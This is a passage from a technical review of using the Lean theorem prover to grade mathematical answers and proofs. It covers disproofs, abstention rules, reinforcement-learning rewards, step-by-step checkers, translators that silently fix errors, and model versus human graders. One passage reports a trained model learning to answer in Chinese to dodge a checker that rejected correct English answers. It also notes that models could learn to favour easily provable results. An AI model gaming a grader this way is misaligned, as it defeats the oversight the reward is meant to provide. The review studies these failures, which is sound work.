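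### Evidence from a disproof

A proof of the negation is much better evidence that a result is wrong than a failed search, because it shows that the formal statement is false. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) gives an example with the false claim that 4 is prime:

`theorem fourIsPrime (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4) : a.Prime`

`theorem fourIsPrimeNeg : ¬ ∀ (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4), a.Prime`

The negation sign applies to the whole claim, including "for every a". The negation of "every n has property P" is therefore "some n lacks property P", which a prover can prove with a single counterexample. A prover that tried to show that every n lacks the property would usually be attempting to prove something false.

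Graders can also use disproofs to check parts of an argument. In an example from *FaithSieve* (2026), Lean verifies the negation of a claim from a written proof, and the system maps that result back to the claim.

A disproof can still mislead if the translation is unfaithful. Let d be the chance that the process disproves a wrong result and e the chance that it disproves a correct one. With half of all results correct, the chance that a disproved result is really wrong is

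$$\frac{d}{d+e}.$$

If d = 0.3, this is 94% when e = 0.02 and 88% when e = 0.04. The prover finds a disproof for only 30% of the wrong results, but a disproof is strong evidence that a result is wrong.

Moalla and colleagues saw such errors when h1, which accepts disproofs as well as proofs, searched for solutions to 236 open problems in Formal Conjectures. Several short disproofs relied on mistakes in the formal statements. For example, the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a hypothesis, so its disproof had no bearing on the actual conjecture.

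If the prover also searches for disproofs, a result it leaves undecided is less likely to be wrong. Suppose it proves 75% of correct results, disproves 75% of wrong ones, and makes no errors. Among 500 correct and 500 wrong results, it leaves 125 of each undecided. An undecided result therefore has a 50% chance of being correct, the same as before the search. With proof search alone, the figure was 20%, because all 500 wrong results remained unproved. Once disproofs have removed most of the wrong results, the undecided ones should count as having no verdict.

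### A test on MATH-500

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) used Lean to choose among a model's answers to written problems. They took 378 problems with short answers from MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, and had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model write 32 solutions to each. They grouped the solutions by final answer, counting equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as the same.

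A second 7B model, trained mainly for coding, translated each problem into Lean together with up to four of its most common answers. It wrote four versions for each answer and had one chance to repair errors. The prover was a fixed set of standard tactics, run with a limit of 20 seconds per script, which is weak compared with the agents on PutnamBench.

Lean proved at least one answer for 105 problems, or 28%. When several answers had proofs, the researchers chose the one that the most solutions reached. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct, depending on the share of the 32 solutions that ended in an answer Lean had proved, which the researchers call proved coverage.

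| Share of solutions with a proved answer | Problems | Problems with a proof | Leading proved answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 283 | 10 | 20% |
| 25% to under 50% | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 50% to under 75% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

The 20% is based on only ten problems, two of which had a correct proved answer. The 96% reflects agreement among the solutions as well as the reliability of Lean. Most of the solutions in that group already agreed with one another, which is itself a sign that an answer is correct. Choosing the most common answer without using Lean was correct for 91% of the problems.

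The published figures give estimates of r and f for these most common answers. About 344 of the 378 were correct, and Lean proved about 89 of those, so r was around 26%. It proved six of the roughly 34 wrong ones, so f was around 18%, though this estimate is rough because there were so few cases. When the most common answer had no proof, it was still correct about 90% of the time, compared with 91% for all problems, so the missing proof was almost no evidence against it.

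Of the 1,403 answers in the analysis, 71% failed before the proof search began because they never had a well-formed Lean statement. Another 19% had a statement but no proof, and 10% had a proof. Only an estimated 43% of the proved statements were faithful, which helps explain why f is high.

Replacing the translation model with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained for Lean, raised the share of problems with a proof from 28% to 79%. The leading proved answer was correct 86% of the time with either model. The 32-billion-parameter version found proofs for only 64% of problems. It wrote well-formed statements about as often, but the fixed tactics could prove fewer of them.

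### When should the grader abstain?

Bourigault and colleagues designed a rule called CovCal that accepts a proved answer only when three measures are high enough:

- the share of the solutions whose answer has a well-formed Lean statement,
- the share whose answer has a proof,
- the lead of the most common proved answer over its most common unproved rival, as a share of all solutions.

It also abstains if two different answers have proofs, since at least one translation or grouping of answers is probably wrong.

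In one of their examples, the problem is to find the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the parabola x² = 8y, with one corner at the parabola's vertex. The correct answer is 16√3, and 88% of the solutions reached it, but its Lean statement was not well-formed. Another 3% of the solutions gave 16, which the translation model turned into the statement 16 = 16, and Lean proved it. The proved answer was about 85 percentage points less common than the unproved one, so CovCal abstains, and a fallback to the most common answer gives the correct result.

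In another example, 84% of the solutions correctly gave 1/16 as the product of four cosines, but none of the translations worked, and CovCal again abstains. It does accept 4005 as the 2,003rd odd number, because all 32 solutions gave that answer and Lean proved 2·2003 − 1 = 4005.

To set the three thresholds, the researchers tested 125 combinations on 151 calibration problems with known answers. Suppose a combination accepts m of these problems and makes k errors. The upper limit U on its true error rate is the solution of

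$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}U^i(1-U)^{m-i}=\alpha.$$

If the error rate were U, a result this good or better would happen with probability α, so a smaller α gives a more cautious limit. The researchers wanted 95% confidence that at most 15% of accepted answers were wrong.

One of the 125 combinations could look good by luck, so the cautious version of CovCal divides the 5% allowance among them, which gives α = 0.0004. In one split of the data, the most permissive combination accepted 35 problems with one error, an observed error rate of 3%. But the upper limit on its error rate was 26%, so CovCal abstained on everything. Fixing that combination in advance would have allowed α = 0.05 and a limit of about 13%. A less cautious version therefore chooses the thresholds on a separate set of problems and tests that choice once.

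The cautious version needs at least 49 accepted calibration problems even if it makes no errors. With the coding model as translator, only about 42 of the 151 problems would have any proof, so it would normally have fallen short, and CovCal abstained on every problem in all 20 random splits of the data. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, it found acceptable thresholds in 17 of the 20 splits, and then accepted about 48% of the test problems with 98% accuracy.

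The guarantee covers the average error rate among accepted answers, not any single answer. It accounts for misformalization because the calibration compares accepted answers with the known correct ones. It holds only if future problems come from the same population as the calibration problems, and it does not cover the fallback answers.

Lean added little accuracy on MATH-500. Using the proved answer where there was one and voting otherwise was correct 89% of the time, slightly worse than voting alone. A rule that answered only when enough solutions agreed answered 89% of the problems and got 97% of those right. Lean proofs might have been more useful on a harder set of contest problems, where voting was correct only 40% of the time, but there were too few proofs and CovCal abstained on every problem.

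### What happens if unproved answers earn no reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader rewards some of them, and training makes answers like those more common. Pythagoras-Prover earned a reward only for a Lean proof that compiled and matched the statement. That rule is reasonable for a model whose task is to write Lean, but if it were applied to mathematics in prose, every correct result that the process could not prove would be graded as wrong.

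This need not ruin training if the errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed a common method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. In their simplified model, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{r-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers become rarer whenever r is greater than f. A process with r = 0.14 and f = 0.02 would therefore still train the model in the right direction, only more slowly than one with r = 0.8.

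Real training has a limited budget, so slower learning can mean a worse model. In experiments on writing Python programs, Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With r − f = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

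However, a prover's failure rate varies with the subject and difficulty of the problem. In the MATH-500 study, the average share of solutions with a proved answer was 31% in number theory but only 5% in calculus and analysis. The share fell from 44% on the easiest problems to 16% on the hardest.

The issue is clear when correct solutions to the same problem differ in how easy they are to formalize. Suppose a prover uses each written solution as its plan, as the prover in *Magenta* does, and a third of the solutions fall into each row of this table.

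| Solution | Chance of a reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, by algebra | 0.80 | +0.49 |
| Correct, by geometry | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Wrong | 0.02 | −0.29 |

Training would discourage correct geometric solutions almost as strongly as wrong ones. If the prover cannot prove any solution to a problem, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model can choose which results to state, training would also favor results that are easy to formalize.

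*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that systematic grading errors can slow training, stop its progress or make the model much worse, depending on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi say that wrongly rejecting correct answers across a whole domain can stop progress. They also describe models that learned to avoid these rejections, including one that answered in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. A model checked by a Lean prover could likewise learn to favor results the prover can prove, though these experiments did not use Lean provers.

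Incomplete coverage does not always do much harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Lean proof served as a check on the model's most common answer. One model trained with this check averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when the rewards came from the true answers.

Leaving unproved answers out of the reward calculation would remove the penalty on correct work. But if the prover finds only proofs, all the remaining answers earn the same reward, and the model cannot learn from comparing them. The unproved answers therefore need disproofs or a second grader. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, a small model rechecked only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This raised the trained model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The study did not report how many answers the small model wrongly accepted.

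## Can a prover grade the written argument, and not only its conclusion?

A prover cannot grade a written argument just by proving its conclusion, because a true theorem can be proved however bad the submitted argument is. To grade the argument, software has to translate each step into Lean without correcting mistakes, then check each step separately. One system that does this finds errors more accurately than its underlying model does by reading the proof. However, translation models often correct mistakes, and a formal checker used in a university course rejected about a quarter of the correct proofs.

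### Proving a theorem and grading a proof

Suppose a contest asks for a proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd integer n, and a student writes:

1. Since n is odd, n = 4k + 1 for some integer k.
2. Then n² − 1 = 16k² + 8k = 8(2k² + k), which is divisible by 8.

Step 1 is false. The number 3 is odd but does not have the form 4k + 1, so the argument covers only half of the odd numbers. The theorem is still true, and any decent prover can prove it.

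| Claim | Lean statement | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem | `∀ n : ℤ, Odd n → 8 ∣ n^2 - 1` | Yes |
| Step 1 | `∀ n : ℤ, Odd n → ∃ k : ℤ, n = 4*k + 1` | No (n = 3) |
| Step 2 | `∀ n k : ℤ, n = 4*k + 1 → 8 ∣ n^2 - 1` | Yes |

Suppose a written proof argues from a to b and then from b to c, but the prover shows only that c follows from a. *FaithSieve* calls this a locality mismatch. A stronger prover makes the problem worse because it can prove more true conclusions without using the written steps.

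When a problem says "prove that", every submission has the same conclusion, so checking only the conclusion gives them all the same verdict. A grader that used an agent with a full score on PutnamBench to check only conclusions would give every Putnam contestant full marks on the proof problems, although the median score is typically zero. On problems that ask for an answer, it would catch wrong answers but accept every right answer reached by a wrong argument.

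In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) require a translated proof to be a complete Lean proof of a faithful statement and to follow the written proof's strategy. Lean cannot check whether the strategy matches, so a judge has to. Most work on provers ignores this second requirement, but grading a written argument depends on it.

### How FaithSieve checks a proof

FaithSieve takes a problem and a proof in numbered steps, and either calls the proof correct or names the first wrong step. It works as follows:

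1. **Split the proof.** A model breaks each written step into smaller ones with a single inference each. Its instructions forbid it to correct errors and tell it to preserve words such as "only", "all" and "unique".
2. **Record what changes.** For each small step, the model writes down the assumptions and the goal before and after. In the example, step 1 adds the assumption n = 4k + 1 and leaves the goal unchanged.
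3. **Choose what to check.** A model gives every transition a suspicion score from 0 to 1. FaithSieve starts with the earliest one above 0.6 and also looks at up to six transitions before it.
4. **State the obligation.** This is the claim that has to be true for the transition to be valid. A new fact must follow from the earlier assumptions, and the cases in a case split must cover every possibility. If a transition adds a fact and also changes the goal, FaithSieve checks the fact first, so that an unproved claim cannot help to justify the step.
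5. **Translate it.** A model writes the obligation in Lean, and a second check scores how faithful the translation is. If the score is too low, the model revises the translation.
6. **Run the prover.** The prover has ten minutes to prove the claim or, if the step looks wrong, its negation. Purely numerical claims go to a computer algebra program instead.
7. **Combine the results.** FaithSieve reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a model weighs all the evidence and decides.

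A failed proof search counts as no result, for the reasons that Bayes' rule gives. FaithSieve also discards a Lean result if the translation never reached the required faithfulness score,

$$S=\sqrt{S_{\text{premises}}\cdot S_{\text{conclusion}}}\cdot S_{\text{overall}}.$$

A model scores each part from 0 to 1. The first two scores measure how well the Lean statement preserves the assumptions and the conclusion. The third averages five ratings, including whether the objects are the same and whether the implication runs in the right direction.

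Suppose a translator turned step 1 into "n = 2k + 1 for some k", which is true. The first part might be 1 because the assumption is intact, and the second might be 0.25 because the conclusion has changed. With an overall rating of 0.6, the score would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Some parts must also meet their own minimum, so a high average cannot make up for a changed conclusion.

In one of the paper's examples, a written proof correctly derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, but then concluded that a = 4/3. FaithSieve kept both equations as assumptions, and Lean proved that a is not 4/3. The correct value is 8/5, but the paper's explanation gives 4/5 because of an arithmetic slip. The Lean proof does not reveal that slip because it establishes only that 4/3 is wrong.

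### What did the formal checks add?

The researchers tested FaithSieve on proofs GPT-4o had written for 350 olympiad and 200 university problems. Doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first error in each proof or labeled the proof correct. The table compares FaithSieve, running on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.4 judging each proof directly in one pass. A verdict is exact if it matches the step the students marked, or if it reports no error in a proof they labeled correct.

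| Proofs | Method | Exact verdict | Correct proofs marked wrong | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Direct judging | 72.3% | 33 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 81.4% | 14 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
| University | Direct judging | 75.0% | 22 of 130 | 4 of 70 |
| University | FaithSieve | 84.5% | 9 of 130 | 6 of 70 |

FaithSieve gave far fewer false alarms, but it did not miss fewer wrong proofs. This is plausible because a Lean proof can confirm that a suspicious step is fine, as it often is, while a mistake that looks correct may never reach Lean. Of FaithSieve's 65 remaining errors on the olympiad proofs, 43 were cases in which it correctly marked a proof as wrong but flagged the wrong step.

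The researchers also removed parts of the system, with these exact scores on the olympiad proofs:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Local review in prose, without formal checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Formal results accepted with little or no faithfulness check | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Whole written steps instead of small transitions | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Direct judging | 72.3% | 53.7% |

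With GPT-5.4, the formal checks added eight percentage points. Using Lean results without the faithfulness filter made the system perform worse than using no formal checks. Checking whole written steps was worse still, and also worse than direct judging. For the much smaller Qwen model, splitting the proof produced most of the improvement, and Lean added only three points. These tests reused saved results from the full system where possible, so they are better evidence of what each part contributes than of how a redesigned system would perform.

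The filter is itself a model, and it accepts many unfaithful statements. Two experts compared 135 Lean statements with the claims they were meant to express. The filter had accepted 105 of the 115 statements they judged faithful, but also 13 of the 20 they judged unfaithful. Six of those 13 were trivial or empty, and others had extra assumptions or a weaker conclusion. Still, 89% of the accepted statements were faithful, largely because most of the translations were faithful in the first place.

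Errors can also disappear before translation. In an audit of 50 proofs, splitting preserved the first error in 43.

In a test on 50 problems, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, 137 times as many as direct judging. The extra tokens alone do not seem to explain its gain over direct judging. On 200 simpler reasoning problems, Qwen3.5-9B got 61% exactly right when used within FaithSieve. A majority vote over 241 direct judgments, which used about the same number of tokens, got 51%.

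### Do translators preserve mistakes?

Step-by-step grading works only if a wrong step stays wrong when translated into Lean. Most tests of translation use correct mathematics, so they cannot show whether this happens. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that also uses wrong steps.

They started with 1,179 written solutions that people had checked and found free of errors, and extracted 12,784 steps, each with the earlier results it depends on. GPT-5.2 then made a small change to each step so that it became invalid. A translator put both versions into Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove or disprove each translation. Two outcomes reveal an unfaithful translation:

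- The original step is valid, but the prover disproves its translation. The translator has introduced an error.
- The altered step is invalid, but the prover proves its translation. The translator has silently corrected the error.

In one case, the original step relied on 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration changed a later 45 to 51. The translator Kimina correctly made x a real number when translating the original step, but made it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumptions contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them, which is why Lean accepted a proof of the wrong one.

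To summarize the results, let R be the share of original steps whose translations the prover disproves, P the share of altered steps whose translations it proves, and M the share of all steps for which the translator produces no valid Lean statement. The share of unfaithful translations is then at least

$$\tfrac12R+\tfrac12P+M.$$

If a translator had R = 5%, P = 30% and M = 10%, at least 27.5% of its translations would be unfaithful. The true figure could be much higher, because the formula counts no fault when the prover fails to decide a statement, so a weak prover can only lower the total. The test also misses translations that change a step's meaning but still have the correct truth value. For example, a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

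The bound depends on the altered steps being invalid. Three models classified 97.8% of them as invalid, and human labels on a sample of 219 matched GPT-5.2's 96% of the time. Leaving out the doubtful alterations changed no result by more than one percentage point.

All four specialized translators that Cornish and colleagues tested often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them on valid steps, also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors much less often. The difference is probably due to training, since specialized translators learn to produce provable statements. Silent correction is useful for formalizing a theorem, but it hides mistakes that a grader needs to see.

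### What happens to an edited proof?

The same problem appears when a model translates a whole proof at once. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small edits to written theorems and proofs from miniF2F and MATH-500. Some edits changed a number or a symbol, and others deleted the justification for a claim but kept the claim. For example, if a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would contain 2x = 16, and Lean would reject that step.

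The table shows how often the Lean version kept an edit to a miniF2F proof instead of restoring the original. For deletions, keeping the edit means leaving the claim without a proof. The figures leave out unclear cases.

| Model | Changed number | Changed symbol | Deleted justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 8% | 21% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10% | 3% | 37% |
| ProofFlow | 33% | 27% | 29% |
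| ProofBridge | 39% | 45% | 14% |

ProofFlow and ProofBridge were the only systems of the seven built to translate proofs, and even they usually restored the original proof instead of translating the edited one. For example, one edited proof included the instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2². Changes to the theorem statement survived more often. ProofBridge kept about 80% of them, perhaps because it treats the statement as fixed and tries to make the proof work.

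The instructions asked for Lean code that compiles, but a faithful translation of a false step cannot compile. The models might have done better if they had been told to preserve errors. Still, the test shows what a grader would get from these models as people normally use them.

Rewording a proof can also change whether a model translates it correctly into Lean. Gui and colleagues had two models paraphrase each theorem and proof without changing the mathematics. They counted a translation as correct if Lean accepted it and a model judged both the statement and the proof faithful. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's success rate rose from 1.2% with the original wording to 12.7% with one of the paraphrases, while ProofBridge's fell from 21.3% to 17.6% with two of them. ProofBridge did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original wording but worse on all four paraphrases. A grader built on such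 a translator could therefore give different marks to two students who word the same argument differently.

### Formal checks on student proofs

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) report in *LeanSide* how a formal checker performed in an advanced linear algebra course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students type a proof or upload a photo of a handwritten one. LeanSide splits the proof into small claims, translates each into Lean, tries to prove it, and explains the result in ordinary language, so students never have to read Lean.

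In 23 study sessions, students submitted 137 proofs, including revisions. Experts found that 56 were fully correct, 57 had at least one wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and four as incomplete, so it rejected 27% of the correct work. It rarely accepted faulty or incomplete proofs. Even if it had rejected all 81 of those, about one in six of its rejections would have been wrong.

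The error rate for a single step was much lower, but a checker needs a very low rate per step to grade long proofs. Among correct steps with a faithful translation, LeanSide wrongly rejected 40 of 1,020, or 4%. The proofs averaged about eight steps, and eight independent 4% chances of rejection give a 28% chance of at least one false alarm. The actual figure of 11 in 56, or 20%, is somewhat lower, perhaps because the errors clustered in certain proofs.

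Some false alarms occurred when students used unusual strategies. LeanSide uses fast models and a prepared collection of lemmas for each problem so that it can respond quickly, but those lemmas do not cover every valid approach. Other false alarms occurred when students left out information. For example, a student may write P = UΣV without saying that the letters are matrices, and LeanSide may then treat them as real numbers.

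Translation was also less reliable for wrong steps, which is consistent with the tests with altered steps. Experts judged 22 of 117 wrong steps (19%) to have unfaithful translations, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones (2%). In 12 cases, the cause was a small slip such as a missing transpose, which left two matrices with incompatible sizes. A claim about the product of such matrices cannot be stated in Lean, so the translator kept revising until the statement compiled. In doing so, it fixed the student's mistake, although it was instructed not to.

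LeanSide's main protection against this is to translate each Lean claim back into prose, without using the original proof, and show the result to students. Students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps, so they could often tell when the system had mistranslated their work. The explanations of errors were less successful. Experts found that 61 of 97 messages about a single step correctly described what was wrong with it. Many of the others described a low-level detail of the Lean proof that the student would never have written down.

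An earlier system from the same university shows how much depends on the translator. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested its translator on very elementary proofs about natural numbers, such as a proof that a + b = b + a. Working step by step with a reference solution, the translator correctly translated 18% of 150 correct proofs. For 30% of 146 incorrect proofs, it correctly translated everything before the error and Lean rejected the wrong step. When it translated whole proofs at once, the figures were 27% and 22%.

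Those results come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and from a strict test that compared each translated step with a reference, so they are weak evidence about current models. One remaining difficulty is that a Lean error can be a mistake in translation just as easily as a mistake by the student. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, but they treated almost any Lean error as the student's mistake.

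### How much may the prover fill in?

Even with a perfect translation, someone has to decide how large a gap the prover may fill. Every written proof leaves out routine details, so a checker that filled in nothing would reject almost all of them. But a strong prover can fill in much more. Suppose a student's whole proof is "This follows easily from the definitions." The only step to check is then the theorem itself, so a prover strong enough to prove the theorem would accept the student's proof.

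A wrong reason for a true claim raises the same difficulty. If a student writes "n² is at least 0 because n is even", Lean can prove that n² is at least 0 for every integer n without using the stated reason. Checking the argument in small steps limits how much a prover can repair, but it can still repair errors within a step.

*LeanTutor*'s incorrect proofs show that a prover's verdict depends on how it is allowed to fill gaps in the argument. The paper creates them by deleting a line from a correct proof. One induction proof omits the line that uses the induction hypothesis and goes straight to saying that both sides are equal. Its system translates each sentence into one Lean command, so Lean rejects the conclusion. A prover that could add commands would supply the missing line at once and find no error.

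For each problem in LeanSide, the researchers prepared lemmas that match the items on the marking scheme. If the prover needs more than one of these lemmas for a single step, LeanSide warns the student that the step is too big. If it needs more than two to complete the proof from the student's steps, LeanSide treats the proof as incomplete. This is close to what a human marker does, but someone has to prepare or review the lemmas for every problem, which is impossible for a theorem whose proof is unknown.

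Magenta instead uses a model to compare the written solution with the accepted Lean proof. On the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Leang and colleagues found that the two did not always match, even though the prover had used the written solution as its plan. They added a final judge, a 375-billion-parameter model, which marks the written solution incomplete if it contains an argument missing from the Lean proof or if the two differ in substance. The system then tries again. With this check, Magenta solved all six problems using a 7-billion-parameter model to write the solutions.

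The judge seems best suited to finding written arguments that Lean never checked. For grading, it matters more to catch the opposite case, where the Lean proof contains an idea that the written solution lacks. Magenta's judge would have to recognize that as a difference in substance, and Leang and colleagues give no error rate for it. They do report that the judge's feedback led to more complete written solutions, and they had a former olympiad medalist mark the solutions independently.

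Jana and colleagues were more cautious when they trained their own system in 2026. They left faithfulness to the written proof out of the reward because they knew of no reliable way to check it. The reward therefore does not train the model to follow the argument it is supposed to translate.

### Which steps suit a formal check?

Formal checks work best on short claims about explicit objects, such as an algebraic rearrangement, the solution of an equation, a claim that a particular number or function has a certain property, or a claim that a list of cases is complete. These are easy to translate faithfully, and a single counterexample refutes a wrong one, as n = 3 does for the false step about odd numbers. Plain arithmetic is even easier to check and does not need Lean.

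Other steps are poor candidates. Some make no claim to check, such as an announcement that the proof will use induction. Some are too vague to translate without guessing, or don't say what kind of object a letter stands for. Lean cannot express some errors, such as a product of incompatible matrices, so a grader should report the failed translation and not let the model repair the expression. An appeal to symmetry may be obvious to a reader but need a long formal proof. Arguments in geometry and combinatorics often depend on a figure or on a way of counting that the text never defines, and the olympiad proofs used to test FaithSieve included neither subject.

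FaithSieve's results by university subject fit this pattern only partly. It gave an exact verdict on all 40 proofs in linear algebra and 39 of 40 in abstract algebra, but on only 18 of 30 in convex analysis. However, direct judging was also most accurate in the two algebra subjects. FaithSieve's gain over direct judging was five percentage points in abstract algebra, ten in convex analysis and 15 in topology, which had only 20 proofs. The algebra proofs may therefore have been easier to grade by any method.

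Even for steps that suit Lean, a disproof is stronger evidence against the written argument than a proof is for it. A proof shows only that the claim follows from what came before, so a reader still has to judge whether the stated reason is the right one and whether the writer skipped too much.

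## How do prover checks compare with model graders and human readers?

When Lean accepts a proof and people have checked the formal statement, the result is more certain than if a human reader or a model had checked the proof. A Lean rejection is much weaker evidence than an acceptance. When grading contest proofs, expert readers and the best model of 2025 each erred about 5% of the time. On harder sets, the leading models of 2026 still err 14% to 19% of the time.

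The three graders also make different kinds of mistakes:

| Grader | How it accepts wrong mathematics | How it rejects correct mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader | Overlooks a flaw, especially in a long argument | Takes an unfamiliar but valid step for an error |
| Model | Believes an unproved claim that sounds like a known result | Flags a valid step |
| Prover | Proves a statement that differs from the intended one | Fails to translate the argument or to find a proof |

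### How often do expert readers err?

In the Open Proof Corpus, the collection of graded contest proofs by Dekoninck and colleagues, two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. This agreement rate gives an estimate of how often a single judge is wrong. Suppose each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

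$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904.$$

This simplifies to p² − p + 0.048 = 0, and the smaller solution is p ≈ 0.051. Each judge therefore errs on about 5% of proofs. (The other solution, 95%, would mean that the judges were almost always wrong.)

The estimate depends on the judges making errors independently. If both miss the same well-hidden flaw, their agreement lowers the estimated error rate even though both are wrong. If 3% of the proofs had such a flaw, an agreement rate of 90.4% would fit an error rate of about 8% per judge.

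The two judges likely made some of the same mistakes, because both could consult the same official solution and, after the first several hundred proofs, a list of possible errors in the proof written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Judges could also decline to grade proofs they found too convoluted, which removes some of the cases where they would have been most likely to err.

Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so the 5% consists mainly of wrong acceptances. The judges marked 43% of the corpus correct. If every disagreement came from an overlooked flaw in the other 57%, each judge would have accepted about 9% of the wrong proofs. A single expert reader can therefore accept a substantial share of wrong proofs, even in a set of contest problems where about 84% are at high-school level.

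### Can models grade as well as people?

Dekoninck and colleagues tested 13 models as graders on 292 proofs from the corpus, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of proofs in a single reading and on 90.8% by majority vote over five readings. Both figures are close to the 90.4% agreement between two people, and with only 292 proofs the margin of error is about three percentage points.

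The labels are wrong about 5% of the time, so even a perfect grader would score about 95%. If GPT-5's errors are independent of the judges' errors, its score of 90.8% implies a true error rate of just under 5%, close to a human judge's. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% a grader would get by rejecting every proof.

Voting over five readings raised GPT-5's score by only 1.5 points. If a grader errs 10.7% of the time, independently on each reading, the majority will be wrong only about 1% of the time, so either GPT-5 repeated most of its mistakes or some of the labels were wrong. A model grader that misreads a proof will often misread it again, whereas in proof search a thousand failed attempts do no harm if Lean accepts the next one.

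Models also tend to grade their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. OpenAI's o3 graded 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of those by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also did worst on their own proofs, although Qwen3-235B did not. A developer who uses a model to check proofs should therefore probably choose a different model from the one that wrote them.

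In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, on two harder proof-grading benchmarks. IMO-GradingBench contains about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 olympiad problems, and Hard2Verify contains proofs that are hard to check. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of incorrect proofs it rejects, ranged from 80.7% to 85.4% on IMO-GradingBench and from 81.0% to 86.0% on Hard2Verify.

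These scores do not show a decline from GPT-5's 90.8%, because the proofs and the measure are different. On IMO-GradingBench, a proof counts as correct only if it earned full marks, so a model can err by accepting a nearly complete solution. An error rate of this size still matters in practice. About 30% of the proofs in the set are fully correct, so if the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, errs equally often on correct and incorrect proofs, only about 72% of the proofs it accepts deserve full marks.

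Using several models may not solve this. On a third test, LeanPRM-Bench, the four models all mislabeled the same 26 of 200 proofs. Each model had an error rate of 20% to 28%, so if their errors were independent, all four would be expected to mislabel fewer than one proof in common. Either these proofs are hard for all four models, or some of the test's labels are wrong. Wrong labels are a serious possibility because the labels come from Lean and another model, without human review.

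Unproved claims are a typical reason for wrongly accepting a proof. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for research questions from First Proof. Each relied on at least one important claim that the model had not justified.

One of the questions concerned a probability measure from quantum field theory. The model's proof relied on the false claim that this measure is equivalent to a simpler one. The claim appeared as "a fundamental result", with no reference. The rest of the argument followed correctly from it, so a reader who doesn't know the field could easily accept such a proof.

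Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a detector that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asks a model whether the claim needs a proof. It caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. The other four used real theorems or valid-looking manipulations where they do not apply, and contained none of the phrases.

Lean is good at catching this kind of error. To use a theorem, a prover has to show that its conditions hold, and the list of axioms shows whether any claim was left unproved. The study is small and its model is old, but the same contrast should hold for stronger models, because how familiar a claim sounds has no effect on whether Lean accepts it.

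### LeanPRM: a prose grader trained with Lean

Training a better grader requires many proofs with reliable labels. Human labels work, but they are expensive. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their judges' verdicts, and its majority-vote score rose from 71.3% to 88.1%, equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, though the training and test proofs came from the same collection.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to produce such labels without human graders. Their method has four steps:

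1. A Claude model receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step has a sentence of ordinary mathematics and a piece of Lean code that is meant to carry it out.
2. Lean checks the code. The model never sees the result, because it would then repair its errors, and the researchers want to keep them.
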